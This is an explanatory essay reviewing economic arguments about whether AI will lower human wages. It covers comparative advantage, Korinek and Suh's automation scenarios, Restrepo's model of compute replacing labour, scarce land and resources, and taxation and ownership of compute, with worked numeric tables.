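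In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) explains why he thinks people will do better than horses did. He argues that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses because they were about 100 times better at everything. AI is not a perfect substitute for people if it can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. Even people with and without a college degree are imperfect substitutes for each other. When AI's advantages are uneven, more AI raises how much people can add to production, because people free AI for the work it does best. Tabarrok accepts that wages could still fall if AI makes the things people produce cheap enough.

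The history of tractors does not fit this explanation very well. Early tractors could plough but could not work among growing crops, and in 1940 about four fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. The horse's remaining advantages protected it for a few decades, but engineers gradually removed them. A tractor introduced in 1924 could cultivate between rows of crops, and rubber tyres, introduced in the 1930s, made tractors much better at hauling.

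The AI in the first example is also an imperfect substitute for the cook, since it is 100 times better at reports but only 10 times better at meals, and the cook's wage still falls to 50 cents. If the AI were only twice as good at cooking, the wage ceiling would be $2.50 when an AI-hour costs $5, which is still very low. A task that AI can't do at all would help the cook most.

Tabarrok also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. Food has become much cheaper, but farmers still earn a living because a tractor lets each farmer produce far more. However, past machines needed human operators, while AI might operate new machines itself. Suppose a better oven doubles the number of meals a person can cook. If only people can use it, the AI's advantage shrinks from 10 times to 5, and the person's wage ceiling doubles. If the AI can use it equally well, the ceiling doesn't change,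 though the person gains from cheaper meals.

Finally, people own AI and will decide how to spend the income from it. Horses did not own the tractors that replaced them, and most of the savings from mechanised farming went to things that horses couldn't provide. The owners of AI may want things that people can provide, such as restaurant meals, health care and handmade goods. Imas expects spending to move towards such things, but Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, again objects that newly invented products will compete for the money.

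Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) takes Trammell's objection seriously but argues that a complete collapse is unlikely. Even if 85 percent of spending went to products with no human work in them, and labour made up only 30 percent of the value of the rest, workers would still receive 4.5 percent of all income. If they receive about 60 percent today, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold to keep total pay the same. By the essay's definition, people become horses only if demand for their labour falls to zero. Demand for horses themselves did not fall that far, as the United States still had about 5.3 million of them in 1999, almost all for recreation.

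### Cheap copies and the cost of staying alive

AI differs from human competitors because it can be copied. If cooks are in short supply, training more can take years, and existing cooks earn well in the meantime. A company with one AI cook can run as many copies as it has machines for. Tabarrok replies that workers have faced growing competition from other people for centuries, yet wages rose because technology and investment grew faster. But the human workforce has never grown tenfold within a few years.

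Every copy of an AI needs hardware to run on, so an hour of AI work can be expensive even if copying the AI is cheap. To cook, an AI also needs a robot, and robots may take much longer to build than computers. If robots remain expensive, people could still earn a reasonable wage in physical work even after AI has made most office work very cheap.

Whether people can live on a low wage depends on prices. If a meal required nothing but labour, falling wages would do the cook no harm, because an hour's pay at the ceiling would always buy one meal. But meals also need ingredients. Here is what happens if the ingredients for a meal cost $2:

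| Price of an AI-hour | Highest hourly wage | Price of a meal | Hours of work to buy a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $102 | 1 |
| $50 | $5 | $7 | 1.4 |
| $5 | $0.50 | $2.50 | 5 |

In the bottom row, two meals a day take ten hours of work, with nothing left for rent. If data centres also compete with farms for land and the ingredients rise to $5, a single meal takes 11 hours. But if AI makes farming so efficient that the ingredients cost 20 cents, a meal takes 1.4 hours. Cheaper food was not enough to save horses when the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, because they also needed stables and a lot of the farmer's time.

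Poor work can reduce a worker's wage to zero. Steve Newman, a blogger, argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that most jobs use up something valuable, which a worse worker wastes. Suppose the human cook spoils one meal in five and the AI spoils none. When an AI-hour costs $5, a meal sells for $2.50. In an average hour the person produces 0.8 good meals, worth $2, and uses $2 of ingredients. A restaurant would gain nothing by employing the person, even for free. Newman adds that explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it.

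### Where the disagreement lies

Smith and Newman agree about more than their essays suggest. In emails that Newman published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, both accept that there should be plenty of work for people if nature or law limits the amount of AI. They also agree that many people could become very poor if AI can do everything, nothing limits it and nobody shares the wealth. Newman doubts that any serious natural limit will appear, while Smith thinks whether one appears depends on the technology.

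How scarce compute must be to protect wages depends on how much AI's advantage over people varies between tasks. If an hour of AI time costs $1,000, a person can earn $20 an hour at a task where AI is no more than 50 times as productive, provided there is enough demand for that task. If AI time costs $50 an hour, AI can be no more than 2.5 times as productive, and if it costs $5, the person must be at least four times as productive as the AI. Smith thinks compute could stay scarce enough for people to earn a good living even if AI is better than them at everything, but he does not claim to know that it will. Tabarrok relies more on AI's advantage being small in some tasks and large in others.

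Managing other workers might be one of those tasks. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms in which people and AI differ in how well they do the work and how well they coordinate it. People who are good at coordination can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every other skill. But in one of the paper's simulations, as AI gets better at the work itself, people who are good only at that work lose their jobs. Coordinators stay employed by moving into teams of AI workers, but their wages fall.

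Even work that people do well may not support them if AI uses up the land and energy they need. Barnett expects limits on land and energy to matter most once technology stops improving. Smith thinks governments could prevent the problem by restricting how much electricity data centres use. Smith also suggests putting natural resources into public ownership and paying the proceeds to citizens, as Alaska does through its Permanent Fund. People would then have an income from the resources that AI needs, even if their work was worth very little.

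## Wages and growth when machines can do all work

Barnett's formula treats AI as a large number of extra workers, so it does not show what happens to wages while machines can do only some tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model this transition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation advances compared with how fast new machines are built, and they can fall a long way before machines can do everything.

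### Tasks in order of difficulty

Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much compute a machine needs for each. Adding up a column of numbers takes very little compute, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. Machines can do every task up to a certain point in this ranking, and that point rises as computing improves. Only people can do the tasks above it.

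New jobs protect workers less here than in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, because they only combine the same small tasks in new ways. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of deciding what you want, typing it, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A new job helps workers only if it includes a task that machines can't yet do.

Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, and a machine produces as much as a worker in any task it can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, at 0.5. Korinek and Suh's formulas then give:

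| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation raises wages because it lets people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, which are limiting output. But each step also crowds workers into fewer tasks. When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, all workers are in the remaining 10 percent, and each of those tasks has almost as much labour as each of the others has machines. An extra worker then adds little more output than an extra machine. At about 91 percent, the two add the same amount, and further automation changes neither output nor wages.

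More machines would delay the fall in wages. With 100 machines per worker instead of ten, the wage at 80 percent automation would be 18.6 instead of 3.7. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 no matter how many machines there are.

### The race between automation and investment

Whether wages keep rising therefore depends on how quickly people build machines. Suppose firms automate a fixed share of the remaining human tasks each year, so that some always remain. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, long-run growth is roughly:

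| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Growth in output | Growth in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| More than 18% | 18% | None, after a fall |

Faster automation is good for wages up to 9 percent a year, because there is plenty of capital to use in the newly automated tasks. Beyond that, there is too little capital for those tasks, and faster automation slows wage growth. Above 18 percent, human tasks disappear faster than capital grows, and the wage falls to what a machine earns. No real economy grows by 18 percent a year for long, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers.

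Human tasks may also have a maximum complexity, since the brain's computing capacity is finite. In that case machines eventually automate every task, and wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are over. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse too, but start to recover around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

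With these values, the wage starts at about 1.4 and ends at 0.5, a fall of almost two thirds. Trammell objects that theory gives no reason to expect the wage to end at this level, which depends on how much capital it takes to replace one worker. If a robot as capable as a person were very expensive to build, the wage could settle much higher, even with full automation.

### When compute can do any work

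Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies an economy that develops AGI and then keeps adding compute. He discloses that he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, so he advises a company that could profit from the future he describes.

In his model, people or compute can do each kind of work:

*amount of work = labour + compute / α*

Here *α* (alpha) is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. It is infinite for work that machines can't do. AGI makes *α* finite for all work, so machines could do any of it, but there may be too little compute to do all of it, or the compute may have better uses.

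Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, because if the energy supply stayed fixed while the rest of the economy grew, people would pay more and more for a little extra. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, literature and customer support may be supplementary, because people would miss them but the economy could grow without more of them.

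In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did it, the value of one more unit would keep rising until it exceeded the cost of the compute needed to produce it. Supplementary work may stay entirely human because its value never rises that far. These definitions are easy to misread because people usually use "bottleneck" to mean a step that AI can't yet do, as Fradkin explains in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast by the economists Benzell and Fradkin.

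### From a product to a sum

Suppose an economy needs paperwork and repairs, and its output is the square root of the amount of paperwork times the amount of repairs, so both are bottlenecks. There are 100 workers, who can each do one unit of either. Machines can also do both, using 1 unit of compute for a unit of paperwork and 4 for a unit of repairs.

While machines can do only the paperwork, and there is enough compute for all of it, people do the repairs:

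*output = √(compute × workers)*

Labour and compute multiply each other, so more compute makes every worker more valuable.

Once machines can do repairs too, a worker who does one saves 4 units of compute. The economy has the equivalent of *T* = compute + 4 × workers to divide between the two kinds of work, and it does best by giving each half. That pays for *T*/2 units of paperwork and *T*/8 units of repairs. The square root of their product is *T*/4, so

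*output = compute/4 + workers*

The product has become a sum. One more worker adds 1 to output, however much compute there is.

The same steps work for any number of tasks if all of them are bottlenecks. Multiplying the first equation by *α* gives *α × work = compute + α × labour*, which measures each kind of work in units of compute. Adding these up gives one total for the economy to divide. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling this total doubles output:

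*Y = A × (Q + α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + ...)*

*Q* is total compute, *L₁* and *L₂* are the labour in each kind of work, and *A* is what one more unit of compute adds to output (1/4 in the example). The result requires enough compute for machines to do some of every kind of work, so that the economy can always move compute from one kind to another. In the example, that takes at least 400 units.

People are most useful in the work with the highest *α* that they can do, because that is where they save the most compute. Their wage is *A × α*, the value of the compute that would replace them. Workers in supplementary jobs that firms have not automated earn less than the value of the compute that would replace them, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

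Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, makes Restrepo's result sound more settled than it is. Restrepo only raises the possibility that much of today's work will never be worth automating, and nothing would raise pay in the jobs that survive for this reason.

### Ten times the income, the same pay

Here is the example economy at two moments after machines have learned to do both kinds of work:

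| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 400 | 7,600 |
| Total income | 200 | 2,000 |
| Income of compute owners | 100 | 1,900 |
| Total wages | 100 | 100 |
| Wage per worker | 1 | 1 |
| Labour share | 50% | 5% |

Total income has risen tenfold, but nobody's pay has changed. If income rises tenfold again, the labour share falls to 0.5 percent, and it approaches zero if compute keeps growing.

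Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and might one day reach 10⁵⁴. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Labour's share of income would eventually be tiny, but the fall could take a while. By these figures, 8 billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers, so compute would have to double at least 16 times to catch up.

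Benzell and Fradkin are wary of results that hold only in the limit. Benzell is over 90 percent confident that the labour share will fall a long way within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5 and 20 percent, but gives less than a 10 percent chance that it will fall below 1 percent. He also thinks real wages will probably be higher than today.

### Higher than which earlier wage?

Restrepo proves that average wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. Suppose a small group of workers leaves the AGI economy and produces everything the old way. If they could earn more than their current wage by doing this, total output would rise. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so their leaving can't raise it. Their current wage must therefore be at least as high as the old one.

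This proof compares AGI with an economy that has no compute at all. Most workers would compare their pay with what they earned just before AGI, which could be much higher:

| | Compute | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No computers | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Computers can do only paperwork | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Computers can do both | 10,000 | 2,600 | 1 |

When machines learn to do repairs, output more than doubles and the wage falls by 80 percent, but the wage is still twice as high as in the economy without computers, as the proof requires. Workers can't get their old pay back by leaving, because each would need 100 units of compute to do the paperwork. A worker and 100 units of compute would together produce 10, but the compute alone earns 25 in the rest of the economy.

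In *Discussion*, their published comments on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. The example shows that this objection is serious, and Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for it. A group's wage drops suddenly when machines learn its last task if compute is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, but the change is gradual if compute is the limit. If machines in the example could do both kinds of work from the start but there was very little compute, the wage would rise smoothly from 0.5 to 1 as compute grew, without anyone ever earning 5.

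Korinek and Suh's wage collapse and Restrepo's wage gain are therefore more alike than they sound. In the table with ten machines per worker, the wage starts at 1 before the machines do any work, peaks at 4.7, and ends back at 1.

### Why Barnett's wages fall

Wages hold up in Restrepo's model because he assumes constant returns to labour and compute, so no other input runs short as the economy grows. Trammell compares robots in such an economy to a larger population, which need not lower wages if capital grows in proportion. He argues that people could still earn a good wage even if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because electricity could produce so much that it would be very valuable.

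Barnett's wages fall because land is fixed. Suppose land receives a tenth of all income in the paperwork and repairs example:

*output = (compute/4 + workers)^0.9 × land^0.1*

If more compute raises total income tenfold, the wage now falls by 23 percent instead of staying flat, and if income rises a thousandfold, the wage falls by 54 percent. Workers who want to produce the old way also need land, and they have to pay as much for it as the AI economy would. Benzell makes the same point about people who go into the forest to carve a knife, since the AI "might need that wood first".

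In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise indefinitely if firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year and no resource is scarce. If a scarce resource such as minerals receives a tenth of income, wages instead peak after about ten years and then fall, because automation continues while the resource limits how much capital is worth building.

Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other inputs are scarce. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that the total of wages and income from land would still rise. A higher total is of little help to workers who own no land. But Trammell thinks the effect of scarcity is weak as long as the economy isn't too different from today's, in which natural resources receive a fairly small share of income.

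Wages can fall even without a fixed input, if owners move capital away from workers. In another of Trammell's examples, capital can either help people work or produce goods without them in automated factories. As the factories improve, owners move capital into them until it earns the same return in both uses. If labour and capital each receive half the income where people work, a tenfold improvement in the factories leaves workers with a hundredth of the capital they used to work with, and their wage falls by 90 percent. If the technology that helps people improves just as fast, wages rise instead.

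### How fast could output grow?

In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows as fast as compute. If AI also does scientific research, it grows faster:

*growth in output = growth in compute × (1 + 1/β)*

*β* (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as knowledge advances. If compute grows by 20 percent a year and *β* is 2, output grows by 30 percent a year.

In Korinek and Suh's version with automated research, growth speeds up until output becomes infinite within a finite time. This result is more extreme than Restrepo's because the models differ in how the supply of machines grows. Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a steady rate, while in Korinek and Suh's model a richer economy builds more capital, which does more research and makes the economy richer still. Wages rise too, even if automation has already pushed them down to the return on machines, because better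 technology makes both workers and machines more productive. Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to stop such an explosion eventually.

Thompson and colleagues question whether even steady growth in compute will last. The performance of microprocessors per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, though they have limits too. From 2014 to 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while the gain from more efficient hardware was 45-fold. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That rate may be too cautious for language models, whose costs have fallen much faster, but robots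 could improve much more slowly.

### The case against relying on a human touch

Restrepo questions the common expectation that care and therapy will stay human because patients want a person. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI worked as well as the best therapists in the world, knew them perfectly, never got tired and was always available. He also doubts that many would keep a sick child from a superhuman diagnosis because the doctor was a machine. In his model, a human touch only means that *α* is high, so making up for the missing person takes more compute, but a finite amount is still enough.

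This is convincing where people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but less convincing for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that compute can hardly replace athletes, because audiences pay to see human struggle and achievement. They accept that this need not slow economic growth, since the economy could expand without more human sport.

If people spend a steady share of their growing incomes on something that only humans can provide, its price keeps rising and workers keep a share of total income. By Restrepo's definition, this work would be a bottleneck, but he assumes that machines can do all bottleneck work. His result that labour's share of income vanishes therefore depends partly on whether rich people will keep spending on human work or move on to new products, which Imas and Trammell disagree about.

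A few examples of work protected from automation are not enough. Benzell mentions a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay a member of a priestly family five silver coins. Even if the recipient must always be human, a fixed payment becomes a smaller share of income as the economy grows.

Societies could also reserve jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". They simulate a government that limits automation to whatever pace raises wages fastest. In the scenario where machines could do everything after 20 years, the government starts slowing automation in year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had. If a government can tax and redistribute that output, workers could be far better off with full automation.

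*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people "will indeed be missed" because someone has to verify what AI does. But in Restrepo's model, AGI can do all work, including verification. The objection is therefore that such an AGI may never exist, for example because AI that checks other AI makes the same mistakes.

### Who owns the compute

In the tenfold example, 1,900 of the 2,000 units of income go to the owners of compute. How well the 100 workers live depends almost entirely on their claim to that income:

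| Arrangement | Income per worker |
|---|---|
| Other people own all the compute | 1 |
| A 10% tax on compute income, shared among the workers | 2.9 |
| The workers own all the compute equally | 20 |

Taxes on wages can't pay for this kind of sharing. A 30 percent tax on wages raises 30 units in both periods, which is 15 percent of total income at first and 1.5 percent later. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that as labour's share of output approaches zero, so does the most a government can raise by taxing labour, measured as a share of output. They would rely mainly on consumption taxes, which owners pay when they spend their income and which discourage investment less than taxes on investment returns do. If AI systems eventually used most output for purposes other than human consumption, these taxes would raise too little, and governments would have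 to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best rate is about 4 percent of that capital a year.

Governments could also spread ownership in advance. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public investment funds that give everyone a stake in AI companies by buying their shares, and "windfall clauses", in which companies promise to share exceptionally large profits. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and distributing the income from it.

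Ownership today is very unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households with wealth often hold it in their homes, and a cheap house is unlikely to gain much value from AI.

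Trammell and Patel expect the gap between rich and poor to widen once capital can replace labour. Rich people save more and often earn higher returns. In the past, their saving partly corrected this inequality because it funded more machines, which made workers relatively scarce, raising wages and lowering the return on capital. Full automation would remove this correction, so Trammell and Patel think only a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

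Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are well below one, which is too low for such a spiral. Trammell and Patel agree that this holds for the past. But the estimates are based on machines that needed people to work with them, so they are weak evidence about machines that can work without them.

The discussion under Trammell's earlier essay includes a more hopeful argument. Governments limit redistribution today partly because high taxes may discourage productive people from working. Robots don't work less when their owners pay more tax, so voters might choose much more redistribution after full automation.

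But Thompson and colleagues warn that owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, and workers would have little economic power to counter it. In the example, a strike by all 100 workers would at first cut the economy's income by half, but by only 5 percent after the tenfold rise.
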